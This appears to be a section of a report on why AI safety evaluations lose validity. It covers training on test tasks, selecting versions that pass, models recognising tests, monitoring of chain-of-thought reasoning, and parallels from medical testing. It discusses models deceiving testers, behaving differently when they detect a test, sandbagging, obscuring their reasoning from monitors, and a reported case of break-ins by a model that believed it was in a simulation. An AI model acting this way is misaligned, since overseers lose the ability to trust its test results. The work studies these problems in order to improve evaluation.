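Practice is harder to judge than contamination, because developers are supposed to train models for the work people will give them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, treat it as legitimate but show how much it can distort comparisons. They tested 56 open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They compared models trained before November 2023 with later ones, because around that time developers began to report mixing instructions and exam-style questions into the early stages of training. They fitted the equation

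accuracy = *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*.

Here *C* is the amount of computation used in training, *c* is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so *θ* is the newer models' advantage over older ones trained with the same amount of computation. *θ* was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

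The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for one test and 600,000 mathematics problems for the other. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and *θ* became too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers trained only some of the older models this way, a similar gap appeared between those models and the rest, and it disappeared once they had trained them all. The newer models' apparent advantage therefore came mostly from more preparation for the tests.

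Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had a clear advantage only after the researchers rewrote the questions in the multiple-choice style of MMLU. A model that had simply memorised the answers should have done well in the original format too.

How practice affects a test's validity depends on the claim the score is used to support. If a customer wants a model to answer multiple-choice questions, the score measures the skill they want. But practice weakens the score as evidence of broad knowledge or general reasoning, which is the larger inference that Salaudeen and colleagues warned about.

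Giving every model equal practice before a test makes comparisons of ability fairer, but it costs the tester money and requires suitable training material, which for some tasks only the developer has. Equal practice would ruin many tests of behaviour. If testers trained every model on examples of honest answers before testing for deception, all the models might pass, and the testers would learn nothing about how they behaved before the practice.

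### Choosing the version that passes

The writer nostalgebraist raised the problem of selection in a critique of Anthropic's safety report on Claude 4. If a developer keeps testing and retraining until a version passes, the released model is certain to pass. Passing is then weak evidence that the model is safe, because a model that had learned only to handle the tested cases, or one that was deceiving its testers, would also have passed. Anthropic staff replied that they had not trained against a fixed set of tests in this way. One of them accepted that repeated rounds of testing and retraining could eventually cause much the same problem even if the tests changed.

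How much evidence a pass provides depends on what the developer does after a failure. In the example with 10% faulty models, suppose the developer discards each failed model and trains a new one from scratch, without using the test result. The first model to pass has a 2.3% chance of being faulty, however many attempts it took. Suppose instead that the developer adjusts each failed model until it passes, without fixing any fault. All 1,000 models eventually pass, including the 100 faulty ones, so a model that passes still has a 10% chance of being faulty.

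*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes this argument with less favourable numbers. It assumes that only 10% of attempts produce an aligned model, meaning one with the values its developers want, and that the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries again, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, and finding it takes five or six attempts on average. If the developer instead trains the model to pass, and a small change is enough to make any misaligned model pass, the chance probably stays near 10%. This last estimate is a judgement about what training would do, as the post acknowledges, while the 50% follows from the assumptions.

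Ordinary development falls between these cases. Developers use earlier versions' scores to decide what to try next, so later attempts are not independent of the test. A reader of the post objected that attempts may also succeed or fail together. If none of a developer's methods can produce an aligned model, discarding failures only delays the release of a misaligned one. A weak test also helps little. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

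*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a response to that post, rejects a strict division between measures for training and measures for testing. It argues that almost any training objective is already somewhat correlated with alignment, and that some measures are more useful in training while others are more useful if kept for testing. This is a fair objection to keeping every useful measure out of training. A developer who knows that a model invents citations should train it not to, and then needs a different way to check whether it still does.

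Choosing the version with the highest score also favours lucky versions. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a model on 200 tasks, and each version has a 50% chance of success on every task. The best version will score between 56% and 57% on average, but its expected score on new tasks will still be 50%. With 10,000 tasks, the top score would be less than one point too high on average. Tests of dangerous behaviour often have only a few hundred cases, so they are more prone to this error than large benchmarks.

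### Old and new test sets

Image recognition offers a long historical check on selection because researchers tuned classifiers for nearly a decade on the same photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted by what each picture shows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs from the same source, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. The classifier with the highest original score dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

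The fall could have had three causes. Researchers might have fitted their classifiers too closely to the old photographs, the new photographs might have been harder, or the sample might have been unlucky. Chance could explain only about one point. If close fitting were to blame, the later classifiers should have lost the most, because they came after more years of tuning. But the order of the classifiers hardly changed, and the new scores followed the line

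new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

A classifier that scored 70% on the old photographs would score about 57.5% on the new ones, and one that scored 80% would score about 68.6%. The gap grew from 10 points to 11.1, so the gains on the old photographs carried over to the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that much of the 11.7-point drop came from the way researchers had matched new photographs to old ones. These researchers used the share of human labellers who agreed that a photograph fitted its label, and errors in measuring that share biased the comparison. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points unexplained.

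Years of selection left the ranking almost intact, so these results are reassuring for anyone choosing between two models. They are less helpful to a regulator with a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 80%, the classifier with the highest original score would have passed on the old photographs and failed on the new ones.

The reassurance also has limits for language models. Developers tuned the image classifiers using the test photographs but did not normally train on them. OpenAI's audit found that language models had learned some test answers directly. Different models may have learned different answers, which could change the ranking. An image classifier also cannot detect that it is being tested and change its answers.

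### Recognising a test

In their study of simulated deployments, Williams and colleagues also measured evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They gave separate copies of the model complete records of its runs and asked whether each record came from a test or from real use. They also had two AI monitors read the model's written reasoning. One looked for statements that the model was in a test of its alignment, and the other looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone would check or grade the work.

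| Measurement | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classified the run as a test | 98.9 to 100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning included metagaming | 0.84 to 76.0% | 0.12% |
| Reasoning stated that this was an alignment test | 1.20 to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

On all three measurements, rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. The traditional tests contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that the detector mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for homework help.

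The first row of the table is evidence that the model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it considers, while working, whether it is being tested. The detector also saw the whole run, including clues that may have appeared only after the model had made its decisions. The other two rows show that the model raised the subject without prompting, but they count only what it wrote down. Since the detector recognised nearly every alignment test and the model mentioned being in one at most 26.8% of the time, testers should not treat the lack of a mention as proof that the model was unaware.

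A fall in such mentions is ambiguous for the same reason. Williams and colleagues found that, in real conversations, the rate of reasoning that mentioned an evaluation fell from 10.3 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 2.2 with GPT-5.4. The newer model may have classified fewer conversations as possible tests, or it may have classified just as many that way without writing it down.

### Behaving differently because of it

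A model could recognise every test and still behave exactly as it does in use. To estimate how recognising a test affects behaviour, Williams and colleagues had AI monitors read the model's reasoning and actions and judge how far thoughts about testing had influenced its decisions. The monitors found such influence more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments. This is some evidence that awareness affects behaviour, but it depends on the monitors' interpretation of what the model wrote. The tests and the real conversations also involved different tasks, so awareness may not be the only reason for a difference in behaviour.

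*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* draws a stronger conclusion from four studies published in 2024 and 2025. It recommends that evaluators assume some probability that a model is trying to detect the test. That is a reasonable precaution, but evaluators can't know how much to discount a good result without knowing how large that probability is.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse in a test than in real use, because a model that thinks nothing is at stake may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Claude Mythos 5 may have done so in the break-ins Anthropic disclosed, since it wrongly believed it was in a simulation.

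The test could miss almost all of a model's misbehaviour if the model misbehaved only when it believed a conversation was real and recognised tests as well as the detector did. Such a model would hold back in at least 98.9% of test runs but in only about 5% of real conversations. Nothing in the study suggests that GPT-5.2 behaves this way.

Testers can measure the effect directly by giving copies of the same model the same tasks with and without the clues. Removing the clues without changing the task is difficult.

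The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which tests whether models sabotage research, separates two reasons a model may suspect it is being tested. One is the task itself, since a request with very high stakes is unusual anywhere. If people give the model the same tasks in deployment, it will be suspicious there too, so the test may still represent its behaviour fairly. Suspicion can also come from the test environment, such as the software that runs the test, and this suspicion would not arise in deployment. The UK AI Security Institute collected records of deployed models at work to distinguish the two. Testers can then concentrate on the clues that make tests differ from deployment, although the high-stakes tasks of most concern may be ones that nobody yet gives to a deployed model.

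### Secret and fresh tests

Keeping the questions secret protects a test against memorised answers. OpenAI recommends protecting published test sets with passwords and marking them with canary strings, distinctive text that lets developers find test material in training data and remove it. OpenAI is also investing in tests that experts write privately.

Secrecy offers less protection against the other routes. A developer who knows the kind of task in a secret test can still train on similar ones. The detector also recognised OpenAI's private tests as reliably as public ones. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes. Although three experts had reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, OpenAI needed further large reviews to find its flaws.

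A secret test becomes less reliable as developers use its scores, even if nobody leaks a question. *BAITBENCH* lists repeated use of the same reserved questions as one way for test information to reach a model, and credits Dwork and colleagues with analysing it. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 sheets of random answers to a test of 200 yes-or-no questions, and receives only a total score for each sheet. They reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then take the majority answer to each question across all 100 sheets. The combined sheet will get about 71% right, but the same person would score about 50% on new questions. Few developers would do this deliberately, but keeping changes to a model that raise its score and dropping those that lower it can have a similar effect over many rounds.

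Writing new questions for each model prevents both memorisation and this gradual leakage, but only until the developer runs the questions and keeps the results. A new set may also be harder or easier than the last, as the new ImageNet photographs probably were, so testers should run some archived models on both sets.

### Signals kept out of training

Developers can also keep one source of evidence out of training. The main candidate is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If automated graders receive only the model's answers and actions, training does not directly reward the model for making its reasoning look innocent. Monitors can then check the reasoning for signs of deception or awareness of a test.

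This arrangement protects the evidence only if monitoring stays separate from training. If a developer finds bad reasoning, retrains the model and checks the reasoning again, the developer has started to select for clean reasoning, even if no grader ever saw that reasoning. The evidence may also weaken for other reasons. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may write less legible reasoning, skip important steps or learn to obscure their intentions.

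Outside researchers usually cannot read the chain of thought. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts from public conversations without it, the average error for dishonest and similar behaviours rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold. The difference was not statistically significant, so outsiders may lose less than expected for the behaviours this study tracked. Deception that a model keeps out of its answers would be harder for them to detect.

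### Tests reserved for a single use

A developer can keep one test sealed until the model is finished, which prevents its results from being used to select or train the model. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend using such sealed cases to compare a changed medical system with the version it would replace. The assessors should not know which system produced which answer.

The protection ends when the result leads to a change. If the model fails, its developer will want to learn why and fix it, which makes the test cases part of development. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that rotating cases does not solve this on its own. The developer therefore needs either cases that have never influenced its choices, or a rule set in advance that limits what it learns from each attempt. A developer could use the test again if it discarded the failed model and ignored the result, but few would discard such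 an expensive model without trying to fix it.

A reserved test can help distinguish the two outcomes in the earlier example. Suppose this second test also has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and training against the first test has not affected it. Among models that passed the first test, it will flag about 5.3% if training removed most of the faults and about 11.4% if training hid them. A company with ten such models would expect about half a flag in the first case and one in the second, too small a difference to detect. If the tests were for faults in individual outputs, 300 outputs that had passed the first test would produce about 16 flags in the first case and 34 in the second, and the company could probably tell which had happened.

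The calculation fails if a model that has learned to pass the first test also passes the second for the same reason, as it might if it recognised both as tests. To check for this, researchers could take models with a known fault, train them to pass one test, confirm by other means that the fault remains, and measure how much less often the other tests then catch it.

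## Medical tests whose targets changed or resisted

Most medical tests are not subject to training pressure. A prostate cancer that a PSA test misses may keep growing, but it cannot pass to other patients, so missed cancers do not make later ones harder to detect. Infections can spread, however, and if a test keeps missing one strain while doctors treat the others, that strain's share of infections can rise. People can also try to beat a test, as when some defendants feign mental illness or some athletes hide their use of banned drugs.

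### A chlamydia strain without the tested DNA

Laboratories detect chlamydia by copying a chosen stretch of the bacterium's DNA until there is enough to measure. Abbott and Roche both designed tests for the same region of the plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosome. The plasmid is a convenient target because each bacterium carries several copies. The tests worked on the usual strains, but in 2006 the Swedish researchers Ripa and Nilsson found a strain that lacked 377 of the plasmid's roughly 7,500 DNA letters, including the part both tests needed.

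An unexpected 25% fall in recorded chlamydia infections in Halland County led researchers to discover a variant that their usual test missed, according to *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology*. They tested samples with their usual Abbott test and with another company's test for a gene on the chromosome, and 13% of the samples were positive only on the second test.

*Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden* (Herrmann, Törner and colleagues, 2008) covers the whole country. Some counties used a test from Becton Dickinson (BD) that could detect the new strain because it targeted a different part of the plasmid. The table gives the share of tests that were positive in the first half of each year.

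| Test used in the county | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott or Roche | 7.8% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| BD | 7.9% | 7.8% | 7.8% |

The steady rate in the BD counties made it unlikely that the fall in the first row meant fewer people were infected. In samples from late 2006 and early 2007, the new strain accounted for 20 to 64% of infections in eight counties that had used Abbott or Roche tests, and for 7 to 19% in four that used BD's. We would expect this difference if the failed tests had left people untreated and infectious. But nobody had assigned the tests to counties at random, and Herrmann and colleagues suspect that the strain had been in Dalarna, the county with the 64% share, longer than elsewhere.

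If a test detects 95% of ordinary infections and none of the new strain, and *v* is the new strain's share of infections, its overall sensitivity is

0.95 × (1 − *v*).

That is 76% when *v* is 20% and 34% when *v* is 64%. The original 95% would still be correct for the ordinary strains, so repeating the first validation study on old samples would not have revealed the problem.

The drop in positive results probably understated the number of missed infections. If the Abbott and Roche counties had kept their 2004 rate, they would have found about 1,700 more cases in the first half of 2006. Herrmann and colleagues cite an estimate of about 8,000 missed cases for the whole year. Untreated people may have kept infecting others, so infections could have been rising while recorded cases fell.

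Laboratories then changed their methods, and reported cases rose from 32,555 in 2006 to 47,099 in 2007, which *Repeat infection with Chlamydia trachomatis* describes as a catch-up effect. In 2008, Abbott released a test that also targeted another part of the plasmid, and Roche released one that also targeted a gene on the chromosome. Roche's test offers wider protection because it would still detect a strain that had lost the whole plasmid, while Abbott's would miss it.

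A different strain escaped another company's test in 2019. *Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis escaping detection* (Unemo, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the test missed two of 158 cases (1.3%) in Örebro County, Sweden, and that a related test caught them. Comparing the two tests revealed the problem while the strain was still rare there. *The 'Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis' escaping detection* describes how Norwegian laboratories then looked for samples on which the same tests disagreed. They confirmed the new strain in 81 of the 97 samples available and found two more mutations that the first test missed.

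### Malaria parasites without the tested protein

Most rapid malaria tests in Africa detect HRP2, a protein that the parasite *Plasmodium falciparum* releases into the blood. They often also react to a similar protein, HRP3. These tests can miss parasites that lack the genes for both proteins. Researchers first described such parasites in 2010, in samples from patients in Peru.

In *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia*, Feleke, Reichert and colleagues (2021) measured how many cases the tests were missing. They recruited 12,572 people with malaria symptoms at 108 health facilities near Ethiopia's borders. Each person had two rapid tests for HRP2, one of which also looked for another *falciparum* protein, LDH. Of the 2,714 people who tested positive for *falciparum* in any way, 361 (13.3%) were negative for HRP2 on both tests but positive for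 LDH.

Such a disagreement can have other causes, so the researchers checked some of the samples for the HRP2 gene, which was missing in about 73% of them. Multiplying 13.3% by 73% gives their estimate that HRP2 tests would miss 9.7% of *falciparum* cases because of the missing gene. The figure was 14.9% in the Tigray region, 11.5% in Amhara and 1.1% in Gambella. Elsewhere in Africa, *Systematic review of the status of pfhrp2 and pfhrp3 gene deletion* found deletion rates from 62% in Eritrea to 0.4% in Angola, although the studies it reviewed used different methods and are hard to compare.

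The evidence that testing favoured malaria parasites without the HRP2 gene comes from their DNA. When a mutation spreads quickly, the DNA beside it spreads too, before reproduction can mix it with other versions. Feleke and colleagues found that parasites without the gene had nearly identical DNA beside the deletion, while the same region varied much more in other parasites. This suggests that one deletion had recently spread from a single origin. Ethiopia had introduced rapid tests in 2004, and its policy required a positive test before treatment, so infections that the tests missed often went untreated.

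The study covered a single period, so it could not show whether the deletion became more common as testing increased. Parasites can also lose these genes without pressure from tests. *Parasite Population Dynamics Shape pfhrp2 and pfhrp3 Deletion Patterns* found that 60% of 159 samples from the Peruvian Amazon lacked both genes, although health workers there had seldom used HRP2 tests. Its genetic analysis found no sign of selection for the deletions. They probably became common by chance after a control programme left only a small population of parasites. Selection by testing is therefore a plausible explanation for Ethiopia, but not for every place where parasites with these deletions are common.

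According to Feleke and colleagues, the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends that a country change its testing strategy if missing HRP2 genes cause the tests to miss more than 5% of *falciparum* cases. *Low frequency of Plasmodium falciparum hrp2/3 deletions from symptomatic infections* reports that Eritrea changed its tests in 2016 and that Ethiopia has since moved to tests for LDH as well.

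A threshold is useful because the replacement may be worse at detecting ordinary parasites. LDH tests had performed poorly in several rounds of WHO checks. Suppose an HRP2 test catches 95% of ordinary infections and none of those without the gene, while an LDH test catches 90% of both. If *d* is the share of infections without the gene, the LDH test catches more when

0.90 > 0.95 × (1 − *d*),

which is true when *d* is above about 5.3%. Switching earlier would miss more patients than it saved. These sensitivities are invented, and a better or worse replacement would change the threshold.

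### People who feign illness

Forensic psychologists must judge whether a defendant who reports psychiatric symptoms is feigning them. To validate a test for feigning, they often ask some volunteers to fake an illness and others to answer honestly, so they know who is faking, just as AI researchers know which models they have trained to have a fault. Alternatively, they can study people whom someone has independently judged to be feigning.

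*Detecting malingering mental illness in forensics* (De Marchi and Balboni, 2018) used both methods with prison inmates in northern Italy. One of its tests was the SIMS, a questionnaire that flags anyone who scores 14 or more.

| Group | People | Flagged by the SIMS |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy inmates told to feign | 35 | 100% |
| Healthy inmates told to answer honestly | 36 | 17% |
| Patients suspected of feigning | 22 | 77% |
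| Patients presumed genuine | 35 | 51% |

A flag multiplies the odds of feigning by about six among the healthy inmates (100 / 17), but by only 1.5 among the patients (77 / 51). The average scores of feigners and non-feigners were 3.80 standard deviations apart among the inmates and 0.43 among the patients. Three other scales distinguished the healthy inmates who feigned from those who answered honestly, but none distinguished the suspected feigners from the other patients.

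The false alarms rose partly because genuine patients, unlike healthy volunteers, have symptoms to report. Similarly, Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging study was a harder test because its fault-free models had harmless oddities.

The second comparison has its own problems. De Marchi and Balboni suspected inmates of feigning if they had received a psychiatric diagnosis only after entering prison and scored low on a general symptom checklist. But someone exaggerating would probably score high on such a checklist. The researchers had also told these inmates to answer honestly, so some may not have feigned. De Marchi and Balboni call their criteria "somewhat arbitrary", and the 77% and 51% are not reliable error rates.

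Larger reviews support the general concern. *Evaluating the Gold Standard* (Green and Rosenfeld) combined 26 studies of the SIRS, a structured interview for detecting feigning. The SIRS classified people more accurately in studies of volunteers told to feign than in studies of suspected feigners. It also wrongly flagged genuine patients more often than people without a psychiatric illness. Results may also depend on who does the research. *A Meta-Analysis of the Miller Forensic Assessment of Symptoms Test (M-FAST)* (Detullio, Messer and colleagues, 2019) found an average gap of 3.82 standard deviations between the scores of feigners and others in studies from the test's development, but 2.03 in independent studies.

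Results from volunteers told to feign do not always differ from those of suspected feigners in the same direction. Brennan (2004) compared the two groups in *Are We Honestly Studying Malingering?*, and the results broadly supported using volunteers. In *Detection of malingering*, a Chinese version of the revised SIRS detected only 20% of people told to feign but 85% of people judged to be feigning. Psychologists therefore cannot correct a result from volunteers by subtracting a standard amount.

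One reason for the difference is that volunteers may not know what a determined feigner knows. Palo Alto University's *You Can't Pull a Fast One on the MMPI-2* summarises a 2021 meta-analysis of 99 studies on coaching for a personality questionnaire with scales for detecting exaggeration. Teaching people how the test detects feigning helped them escape detection, while teaching them about the illness did not. Coaching about the test reduced the effect size of one scale by 40% and that of another by about 10%. The scales still worked, but a psychologist who relied on results from uncoached volunteers would overestimate how well they detect coached feigners.

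Evaluating a test on suspected feigners can also make it look better than it is. Palo Alto University's *SIRS-2 Not as Useful as SIRS for Identifying Feigned Psychopathology* describes a study that used other feigning tests to identify 39 patients who were probably feigning. The original SIRS detected 34 of them (87%). But a patient who fooled all the tests would not have been in the group, so the true sensitivity may be lower.

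The SIRS's designers had already revised it in 2010 because it flagged too many trauma patients. The new version caught only 21 of the same 39 patients (54%), so the attempt to reduce false alarms seems to have made the test much less sensitive. Psychologists now generally advise against relying on a single test and recommend comparing its result with interviews, records and other people's accounts.

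### Athletes and the biological passport

Erythropoietin (EPO) is a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles. Athletes can inject a manufactured version to improve their endurance. Before there was a good direct test, cycling and skiing authorities barred anyone whose red cells made up more than 50% of their blood by volume. According to *Examining the Current and Future Scientific Field of Antidoping*, this rule removed the leader of the 1999 Giro d'Italia the day before the finish. But an athlete with a natural level of 42% could use EPO to raise it to 49% and still compete.

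Laboratories later learned to detect manufactured EPO directly, but some banned substances remain detectable only briefly. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) therefore introduced the Athlete Biological Passport in 2009 to supplement the direct tests. It compares each new blood sample with the athlete's own earlier ones. One of its main measures is

OFF-score = haemoglobin (in grams per litre) − 60 × √(percentage of young red cells).

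Suppose an athlete normally has 150 grams of haemoglobin per litre and 1% young red cells, for a score of 90. After a course of EPO, haemoglobin is 160, and young cells have fallen to 0.49% because the body has responded to the surplus by making fewer new cells. The score is now 160 − 60 × 0.7, or 118. Both blood values might be normal for someone else, but the change is suspicious in this athlete.

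A result outside the athlete's own 99% range goes to a panel of experts, as *Whispers in the Blood* explains. This review is needed because repeated testing gives an innocent athlete many chances to be flagged. If 1% of innocent results fall outside the range and the results are independent, about 10% of innocent athletes will have at least one suspicious result in ten samples. The authorities can use the passport to decide whom to test directly, or they can use it as evidence of doping.

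*Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* reports more than 180 rule violations since the passport's introduction, but that count does not show how many dopers the passport missed. Researchers can estimate its sensitivity by giving volunteers EPO. In one such trial, *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists*, the passport identified 91.3% of the volunteers who had received EPO. The researchers expect a lower figure in practice, because athletes may take smaller doses and testers do not know when they took them.

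Athletes can also remove some of their own blood, store it and put it back before a race. According to *mRNA Biomarkers in Dried Blood Spots May Improve Detection*, the passport is the only method WADA accepts for detecting this, and in an earlier study it flagged 63% of people who had given 450 ml of blood. Another approach is to test urine for chemicals from the plastic storage bags, but *Circulating microRNAs as Biomarkers for Detection of Autologous Blood Transfusion* notes that athletes might switch to bags without those chemicals. The passport is harder to avoid this way because it measures the extra blood cells that athletes want.

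AI testers could apply the same idea to successive versions of a model during training. If a model stops inventing citations in tests but users report as many invented citations as before, the change in test results deserves investigation. This comparison is less reliable than an athlete's passport, because training can legitimately change a model much more than an athlete's body normally changes.

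### Surveillance for missed cases

Abbott's and Roche's chlamydia tests both failed because they had the same target, so a laboratory that checked one company's result with the other's test would not have found the error. A test that worked differently did help. There is the same reason to check an AI judge against hospital records and not only against another judge.

Laboratories can look for a new strain that their usual test misses by running a second test on a random subset of samples. Suppose 8% of people tested have chlamydia and the new strain causes 5% of those infections. One sample in 250 then contains the new strain. By the rule of three, a laboratory that ran the second test on 750 random samples would have a 95% chance of including at least one with the new strain. Waiting for a noticeable fall in positive results would take longer, and the fall might have a harmless cause.

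The Swedish comparison between counties also suggests a way to monitor AI systems. Suppose two hospital groups use the same AI scribe but different judges to check its notes. After an update, one judge's flag rate falls from 8% to 5%, while the other's stays at 8%. If the update had made the notes safer, both rates should have fallen. The first judge may have stopped detecting some faults. Clinicians should read a sample of the notes on which the judges disagree.

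### Rules for withdrawing a test

The WHO threshold gives health ministries a reason to act before everyone agrees that a test has failed. AI developers need such a rule even more, because a company planning a release has an incentive to explain away evidence that its evaluation has failed. The company could put the rule in a change control plan for the evaluation. For example, it might replace a judge if more than 5% of confirmed unsafe notes contained a fault the judge could not recognise. If clinicians collected 60 unsafe notes without using the judge, and none contained such a fault, the company could be fairly confident that the share was below 5%.

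The malaria rule counts only the cases a test misses because the parasite lacks the gene. Laboratories can confirm this by checking the parasite's DNA. When an AI evaluation misses a fault, researchers may not know whether the model learned to hide it, the test never covered it, or the test missed it by chance. They would usually have to set a limit on total misses, which is a cruder rule because even a sound test misses some cases. A rule for whole models would be even harder to set, since few developers could assemble 60 models with a confirmed natural fault.

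### Faster change and fewer trusted tests

These failures took years to develop. The share of positive chlamydia tests in the counties using Abbott or Roche tests began to fall in 2005, and researchers identified the cause in 2006. In Ethiopia, the survey began 13 years after the country introduced rapid tests. An AI developer can see a score, retrain the model and run the test again within weeks, so if the test is checked only once a year, several versions might pass it after it has stopped working.

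Adding a second target also protects an evaluation against training less than it protects a medical test against mutation. Bacteria mutate at random, and few will lose two unrelated targets at once. If the chance of losing each were one in a million and the losses were independent, the chance of losing both would be one in a trillion. But a developer can weaken two evaluations in the same training run by training on the results of both, unless one is a reserved test.

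Coached defendants and doping athletes are a closer parallel to AI evaluation because they change their behaviour to suit the test. But an athlete can try only one dose at a time, while a developer can test thousands of model versions or answers and keep the best.

Medical researchers also had reliable ways to check some of these tests. Laboratories could settle a disagreement about chlamydia or malaria by examining the DNA, and anti-doping researchers know which of their volunteers received EPO. Outside their experiments, psychologists have no such check for feigned illness, and the error rates there remain the most doubtful of the four cases. Evaluations of computer code or clinical notes are more like the infection tests, because experts can often inspect the output and find the fault. Evaluations for deception are more like tests for feigning, because when two of them give conflicting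 results about a model, there may be no third method for determining which is right.
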